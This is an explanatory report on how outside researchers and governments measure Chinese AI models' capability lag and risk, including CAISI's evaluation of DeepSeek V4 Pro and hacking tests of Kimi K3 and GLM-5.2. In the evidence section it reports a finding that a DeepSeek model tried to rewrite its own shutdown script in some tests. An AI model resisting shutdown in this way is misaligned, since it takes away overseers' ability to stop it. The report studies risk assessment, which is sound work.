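# Measuring AI risk and monitoring AI development in China from outside

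## What outsiders want to know about Chinese AI and what they can observe

Several Chinese companies now build general-purpose AI models that come close to the best in the world. Like AI companies elsewhere, they keep their training logs, internal tests and release discussions mostly private. Foreign governments, businesses that use the models and independent researchers, some of them in China, therefore rely on external assessment, which means judging an AI system or its developer without access to the developer's internal records or staff. They test the models they can access and read what companies and regulators publish. They also use indicators, which are observable measures such as test scores or patent counts, to infer what outsiders cannot observe directly.

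Much of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In August 2026 the consensus in Silicon Valley was that the leading open Chinese models were roughly six months behind the leading American ones, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford. He added that measuring such capabilities is "fraught". In June, the Axios article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress toward the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security and reported industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk. Some of that confusion comes from failing to distinguish how capable the models are, how much harm they could do, and how carefully their developers behave.

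### Capability, harm and care

Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, such as writing working software or carrying out a long task with tools. Assessors report it either as a level or as a capability lag, the number of months since the leading models reached the follower's current level. In *Red Lines* (2026), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Daniel Remler argues that governments should look at the level, because a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack on its own endangers its victims whether or not an American model could do it better. The lag also matters for planning. Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI proves dangerous in an unexpected way, American developers will probably encounter the problem first, which may give Beijing time to react.

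How much harm a model could do depends on its capability, its safeguards (the training and filters meant to make it refuse or block dangerous requests) and its spread (who has it, and with what skill and equipment). Webster illustrates this with Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that found long-standing flaws in widely used software. A criminal who downloaded an equally capable model would lack Anthropic's skilled security team and computing power.

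The Chinese developer DeepSeek takes a similar view in a risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai, the company holds that risk depends on a model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. On this view, a model that is able to deceive people poses a different risk from one that also tends to do so.

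The spread of a model matters a great deal because nobody can reverse it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of advanced models, warns that developers cannot contain a model after such a release. Other people can fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. A second-best model may therefore be more dangerous than the best one if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, while the best one stays on a well-guarded server.

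A developer shows care by testing for dangerous capabilities before release, acting on what it finds and reporting it truthfully. Tests of the finished model give only indirect evidence of this. In October 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing it for download (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A low score on a hacking test would be consistent with that announcement, but also with a model that had never been good at hacking. To tell the two apart, an assessor would need the version from before the change, which Moonshot holds.

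### Who is asking

Governments mostly want to know the worst that a hostile state or criminal could do with a model after removing its safeguards, and they want to know quickly. Remler complains that by June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months after release, and he proposes a limit of 72 hours. China's own government has a similar worry, since attackers could turn an openly released Chinese model against Chinese networks. But it is less of an outsider because, as Remler notes, Chinese rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

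Standards bodies, whose task is slower, need tests that different laboratories can repeat with the same result and thresholds precise enough to write into a rule.

Companies that adopt the models ask narrower questions. The state news agency Xinhua named Airbnb and Pinterest among the American users in *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026). Such a company needs to know whether a particular version does a particular job and where its data goes. Samm Sacks, a China technology expert quoted in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model.

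Researchers want to explain and compare Chinese AI models. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has described Chinese open models as important research samples for overseas institutions, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily.

The same finding can therefore matter a great deal to one user and hardly at all to another. A model that readily helps with malicious code is a serious concern for a security agency but a minor one for BOE, a Chinese display-panel maker that has built a factory system on domestic open models.

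### The developers and their weights

Scientific American describes a large language model as an enormous collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the system can produce humanlike text. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The alternative is API access, in which customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the parameters. A fully "open source" model would also include the training data and code, but most of the models that people call open are only open-weight, as Ngor Luong explains in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress.

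Six developers appear repeatedly in outside assessments. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It releases weights mainly under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. In July 2026, Moonshot AI published a technical report and the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models, including GLM-5.2, which is open. MiniMax, in Shanghai, is known for open models for coding and for agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. In August 2026 it announced another open release, as Zhang reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026).

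The two large technology groups are harder to classify. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models openly, but in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the reason was commercial, since Alibaba gains from bringing customers to its large cloud business. The company went back to releasing the weights of its top model with Qwen 3.8.

ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, is the least clear case. Remler writes that a wave of models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026, including one from ByteDance, had open weights, but he makes this claim about the group as a whole. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), lists the 25 top-scoring open models of December 2025, and none is from ByteDance. An assessor has to check separately whether each ByteDance model has open weights.

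A company thus chooses whether to make each model open, and it can choose differently for the next one. DeepSeek's new policy, for example, requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, as ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### Evidence by the access it needs

| Evidence | Who can get it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
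| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | They show what the model can do and how easily a user can remove its safeguards. |
| API access | Anyone whom the provider accepts as a customer | It shows how the model behaves in ordinary use, with the provider's filters in place. |
| Published documents | Any reader, often only in Chinese | They show what a developer claims to have built, tested and promised. |
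| Official registers and statistics | Any reader, as far as the authorities publish them | They show which services have official clearance and how large the sector is. |
| Physical traces, such as chips and data centres | Analysts with trade, spending or site data | They show roughly how much computing power a company or country could use. |
| Internal records | Staff, and officials with legal powers | They show what a developer knew before a release and what it did about it. |

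China's models have been unusually easy to test from outside because their weights can be downloaded. American developers generally keep their most capable models on private servers, so a tester depends on an account that the company can close and a service that it can change. A downloaded model doesn't change, so two laboratories in different countries can run the same file, repeat each other's experiments and publish the results without asking the developer. They can also do things that an API seldom allows, such as studying the model's inner workings or training it to stop refusing requests to see how much work that takes.

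This method can be expensive. Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Testers with less money can pay to use a copy hosted by a third party.

Tests of the weights and tests of the service can also give different results. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety research organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews. The 40% rate applies to the model that people download, because the filters run on DeepSeek's servers and are not included with the weights, while the 12% rate applies to the filtered service. DeepSeek's policy now calls for risk tests without those filters on every model that it plans to release openly.

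Open weights make capability easier to measure but spread harder to follow. Anyone can run a downloaded model on their own machines, so no central source has complete data on use, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. One count put the Chinese share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, and Xinhua gave 41% for the year to July 2026. The share is clearly rising, but downloads are a rough measure of use, because one firm may download a file a hundred times while another serves a million customers from a single copy.

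The remaining kinds of evidence are weaker on their own. Published test scores often come from the developers. Meinhardt and colleagues say that when US government testers checked such scores, many leading models performed differently from what their developers had reported. According to Lawfare, China's register of AI services held 748 entries at the end of 2025, with 435 further filings for applications built on registered models. Lawfare also says each applicant must write a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages. The self-assessment goes to the regulator, and a register entry is a poor substitute for it.

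Physical evidence also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Luong cites one estimate of under $40 billion for 2025 capital spending by China's major cloud providers and another of $98 billion for the whole country.

Internal records would be the most direct evidence of how careful developers are, but they may contain less than a foreign reader expects. Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government, according to an interview with the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan that Jeffrey Ding summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

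### Who regulates and who tests

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services and keeps the register. TC260, a committee that works under the CAC, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how TC260 publishes a non-binding framework of risks and countermeasures, then turns parts of it into standards within months. The committee issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 and version 3.0 a year later.

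Three other bodies in China test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, invites companies to submit models and issues certificates, but leaves most names out of its published results. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes its own risk evaluations and wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. Concordia has run a public platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models and launched its second version in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

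The main government testers outside China are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so readers of translated Chinese policies or test reports may not know which is meant. Specialists writing in English usually use "safety" for the harm that AI systems may cause through accidents or misuse, and "security" for attacks on the systems themselves, such as the theft of a model's weights. Concordia AI made this distinction in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and wrote "AI safety/security" wherever the Chinese was ambiguous.

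Other translators pick a single word, but they differ on which one. One Chinese standard has the official English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly wrote "safety". A reader who searches for only one of these words will miss related documents that use the other.

*Anquan* can also mean political control, and this meaning is more misleading. The China Media Project explains in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that a national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity.

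The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on that subject. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models gave stock statements about government support for ethnic cultures and named no programme, while Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but surrounded them with official phrasing. A high *anquan* score can mean that a model reliably avoids such topics, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model would refuse to help someone make a pathogen.

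Some Chinese *anquan* documents deal with more than censorship. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, found that TC260's 2025 framework warns about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control as well as political content, which they still expect to take priority. Remler comes close to treating all such documents as censorship when he writes that China's AI governance framework "is not about safety in the Western sense". Sheehan and Singer's reading fits the text better, though political content has driven most of China's binding rules on AI so far. Before relying on a Chinese test's score, a foreign reader has to check whether its questions cover weapons or loss of control.

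## Measuring the capability gap: the US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. It was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, but CAISI placed it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as implying a lag of only about two months. The two estimates differ mostly because the organisations chose different tests.

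### Nine benchmarks in five domains

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. CAISI used nine benchmarks, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI itself ran V4 Pro on cloud-based Nvidia chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions are not public and developers are unlikely to have trained on them. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model has to recreate a working command-line tool in another programming language. The other is a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation does not publish this set, but a few outside parties may have seen it.

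CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find hidden text. CAISI drew them from a platform that Arizona State University developed. Of the other six tests, SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software, GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience contain advanced science problems, and the three mathematics tests come from student competitions.

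The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic made Opus 4.6. CAISI weighted all domains equally, and all benchmarks equally within each domain. The last column gives the resulting weight of each of the nine tests.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
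| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) | 20% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 10% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Reasoning | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 | 20% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 6.7% |
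| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 6.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 6.7% |

For the software and hacking tasks, every model used the same simple agent program and had a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The budget was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer because a model with a larger budget can try more approaches.

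They also keep every model from performing at its best. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent program and budget. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that UK AISI's cyber exercises allow 100 million tokens. CAISI's scores are therefore better evidence of how the models rank than of the most each can do.

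### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out in February and March. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

CAISI's own scores largely support DeepSeek. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. On those six benchmarks alone, the two models would look about equal. V4 Pro was much further behind Opus 4.6 on the other three: it scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, and 32% against 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 33 to 39 points on each of these three.

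The weighting makes these results count for more. Each domain has the same weight, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counts three times as much as a mathematics competition. PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond together make up half of the total. If all nine benchmarks had counted equally, the three would have made up a third, and V4 Pro would have come out closer to the frontier. Both weightings are reasonable, and the size of the lag depends on which one is used.

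The hacking score, which carries a fifth of the weight, is also less certain than it looks. V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 challenges, and CAISI used those results to estimate its score on the full set statistically.

CAISI set out to reproduce only one of DeepSeek's results, on GPQA-Diamond, and got the score that DeepSeek had published. This is some evidence that DeepSeek did not inflate its numbers, even though CAISI wrote that V4 Pro "scores better on DeepSeek's self-reported evaluations". DeepSeek's scores may well be accurate and still give too favourable a picture, because DeepSeek also chose the tests. CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well, though a suite chosen in advance can still be designed in a way that favours one side.

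### From test scores to months

To combine the scores, CAISI used an approach inspired by item response theory (IRT), a method from educational and psychological testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. CAISI treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

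p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time, and its probability of success approaches 100% as θ rises above δ. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best reproduced the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It chose this version of IRT, which has only one parameter per task, its difficulty, because it is simple and predicts results well.

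The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. (CAISI describes this as threefold odds for every 200 points, which is nearly the same.) GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, so it should succeed about 93% of the time.

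How much this gap affects success rates depends on the difficulty of the task. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 43% chance of solving a hard task that V4 Pro solves 5% of the time, but an advantage of less than five percentage points on an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time. The mathematics competitions, on which all four models scored at least 90%, therefore do little to distinguish them.

The model assumes that the 14-fold ratio holds for every task, but the table shows that it does not. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition and came within five points of it on FrontierScience. Its score of 800 averages uneven abilities. A company that wants help with mathematics would learn more from the table's individual rows than from the overall score.

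CAISI then converted the score gap into time by plotting the models by release date and fitting one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, roughly eight months. The 95% margin on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, as CAISI's comparison suggests, the American frontier rose by some 460 points in the eight and a half months up to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress, so random error cannot explain CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek.

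### Objections to CAISI's test

The German technology site The Decoder remarked in its article on the evaluation, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips, so it has some stake in the result. It is less obvious which result would suit the department, because a wide gap suggests that the restrictions work and a narrow one is an argument for tightening them.

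CAISI's best defense against the charge is that it fixed the tests in advance and published its formula and weights. Reproducing DeepSeek's GPQA score also helps, but it shows only that CAISI ran the model correctly on questions with short answers. CAISI's agent program may still not suit V4 Pro, and that program matters on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the gap is large.

CAISI's results have some support from a source with no American agenda. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, told China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Chinese models were broadly comparable with leading foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in more demanding reasoning and tool use, which is close to the pattern in CAISI's table.

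The private tests raise a different problem, since nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench or judge whether its tasks are fair. CAISI promised in its evaluation to publish a detailed description later, but releasing the tasks themselves would spoil the test, because developers could then train on them. The result depends less on CAISI's own work because V4 Pro fell behind by similar amounts on ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose puzzles and challenges were written by other organisations.

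Even a private test can leak, and here a leak would mainly favour the American models. To test a closed model, CAISI has to send the questions to the developer's servers. CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it had arranged itself, so DeepSeek never received the questions. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on them.

CAISI's cost comparison is also open to challenge, because it compared V4 Pro with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI says it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That model's score of 749 was also close to V4 Pro's. The comparison was a harder test for DeepSeek than one with an expensive American flagship would have been.

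The calculation covers only tasks that both models solved, so it doesn't count money spent on failures. It also omits PortBench, because CAISI's cost method could not yet handle its scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems.

### Percentages, points and months

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", which seems to conflict with CAISI's conclusion. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 by 2.7%. That puts the ByteDance model at about 1,464.

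These points come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The scale works like a chess rating, so a difference in points corresponds to a win rate. A lead of 39 points gives odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so voters prefer the leading model in about 56% of the comparisons where they pick a winner.

The 2.7% figure has no such meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%, without changing voters' preferences or the 56%. Comparing two gaps on the same scale makes more sense. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1, with 1,400 points, trailed the leading American model by 0.4%, or about six points. The gap was therefore larger in March 2026 than a year earlier, although the lead had changed hands several times in between.

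Votes also differ from CAISI's tests because they measure how helpful and pleasant to read people find an answer. Voters seldom check whether a program of several thousand lines works, and both models can answer many everyday questions well. A model could therefore be eight months behind on hard tasks and still win 44% of such votes.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, also expresses the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg's figures as 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. If these are differences in the share of questions that models answer correctly, a gap of zero would at least mean equal scores. But such a difference shrinks as all models approach full marks, even if the follower stays just as many months behind.

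The research group Epoch AI measures the gap in months. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but with two parameters for each benchmark, its difficulty and how steeply scores on it rise with ability. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and looked for the last date on which the leading American model had been no better. It counted models within one ECI point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

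In a later Epoch AI study, the size of the lag depended on the definition of catching up. The study compared the best open-weight models, a group that Chinese developers dominate, with the best closed ones from January to late May 2026. Epoch recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By this rule the average lag was four months. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, using the same models and test results. A report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

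The Decoder contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the two trend lines move apart, with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap holds fairly steady. The two are easier to reconcile than the article suggests, because if progress speeds up on both sides, a follower that stays eight months behind will fall further behind in points. CAISI describes the lag as roughly eight months and does not say that it has grown.

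### Kimi K3 and the choice of index

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, seemed to have closed most of the gap. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 points out that Moonshot's selection favoured some abilities, since 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent work and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

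In the same article, scaling01 distinguishes the usual backward-looking lag from a forward-looking lag, a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level.

On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were released 49 and 37 days before it, so its backward-looking lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, it scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 February and 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing K3 with smooth trend lines instead of neighbouring models gave longer lags of 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

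Agent work and short coding tasks, where K3 is strong, make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, which does not adjust for how hard each benchmark is. The ECI does adjust for difficulty. It also draws on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Artificial Analysis's index may be more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant. The ECI is a better measure of general capability, though its result for K3 was uncertain.

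K3's ECI score of 155.5 was scaling01's own preliminary calculation, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's data from May, the ends of that interval match GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so the lag could have been between about three and seven months. The narrower range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the release dates of the two neighbouring models.

To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Extrapolating the trend of all leading Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after Mythos, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Extrapolating Moonshot's steeper trend gave late December 2026, about eight and a half months after Mythos. Both lags are longer than the backward-looking lag. Mythos was well ahead of earlier models, and Anthropic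 was gaining about 25 ECI points a year, compared with about 14 for Moonshot.

The long-run forecasts differ even more. Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the trend lines for Artificial Analysis's index, but never on those for the ECI.

### Public tests, borrowed answers and unreleased models

All these estimates probably share some errors. For example, when developers train their models to do well on public benchmarks, or on material that contains the answers, scores rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason, so its own estimate may be too low.

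In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 44% on the private PortBench. Training on public tests could explain this drop, but GPT-5.4 mini fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%, and V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose hacking challenges come from an existing platform. A simpler explanation for all these results would be that PortBench and the hacking challenges are harder, and both models are weaker than the leaders on hard tasks. CAISI's results don't show how much of V4 Pro's drop came from training on public tests. Measuring that would require equally difficult public and private versions of the same test.

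Another source of error is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users with links to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output in training.

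A distilled model has the abilities it shows in a test, but a good coding score may be a poor guide to its other skills. Distillation mainly passes on abilities that appear in the stronger model's answers. American developers block many requests about hacking and weapons, so scaling01 expects distilled models to be weaker in those fields. GLM-5.2's modest result in UK AISI's cyber tests fits that expectation but doesn't prove it.

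Distillation also makes the lag a poor measure of what Chinese developers could do alone. If they depend on American models, a new American release can help them advance, and better protection of those models can slow them down. The size of this effect is unknown. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, which could be a sign of large-scale distillation, but scaling01 treats this as weak evidence. Catching up is easier than leading, and the fastest Chinese developers may have made lucky bets.

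Outsiders can also test only released models. Epoch gives this as a second reason its estimate may be too low, since leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best systems. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had stronger unreleased models when K3 came out, scaling01 argues, and their delay in releasing them explains much of the apparent catch-up.

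Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at Zhipu (now Z.ai), made a similar point in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, saying that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models. This warning may serve Zhipu's interests, even though it is a Chinese developer. When executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave similar warnings in January 2026, one analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing for permission to buy Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

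Training on public tests and withholding models both tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one, although Chinese companies may withhold models too. The true lag in mid-2026 was therefore probably longer than Epoch's four months, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Estimates since October 2026

In October China Daily reported that the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence had fallen to about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In the same article Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said the lag had been two to three years until DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months. The earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which the lag never exceeded 14 months after the start of 2023. Zhang cited no test to support the newer figure.

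By late November, news reports described actual and possible delays to Chinese models. American developers had made their models harder to distil, and on 19 November a US rule took effect requiring licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the model was behind schedule and might not appear until 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin adds that the longer gap would move Kimi K4 to about mid-2027.

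Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026), an analysis published by Tom's Hardware the same week, on 27 November, warns in its headline that Chinese models "may fall behind" by "up to nine months". This figure concerns the future, and the headline attributes it to no test or index, so it should not be treated as a measurement like CAISI's eight months or Epoch's seven.

The delays show why a lag measured today is a weak basis for planning. Some American researchers want their country's developers to slow down to leave more time for safety work, and they need to know whether Chinese developers would then catch up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December 2026), argues that the current lag cannot answer this. It distinguishes capability that Chinese developers build with domestic computing power, talent and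 data from capability they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If American developers slowed down and also cut off distillation, Chinese developers might gain much less of the second kind, and the gap could close more slowly than the recent trend suggests. Testing that prediction would require estimating how much each source contributes, which benchmark scores do not measure.

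## Testing for dangerous capabilities from outside: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Government testers also measure dangerous abilities directly, because a company can't judge from a lag in months whether a criminal could use a particular model to break into its network. In July 2026 they published results for two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

K3 was the more urgent case because Moonshot, which announced it on 16 July, planned to release the weights by 27 July, and nobody can recall weights once they are released. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability, which they updated on 12 August. They placed K3 well below the newest American models but above GLM-5.2, which in June had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

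### Two tests of hacking ability

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The 16 possible milestones range from making the program crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Since patches for these flaws already exist, the test measures the danger to people who haven't updated their software. It doesn't measure whether a model can discover new flaws.

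The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
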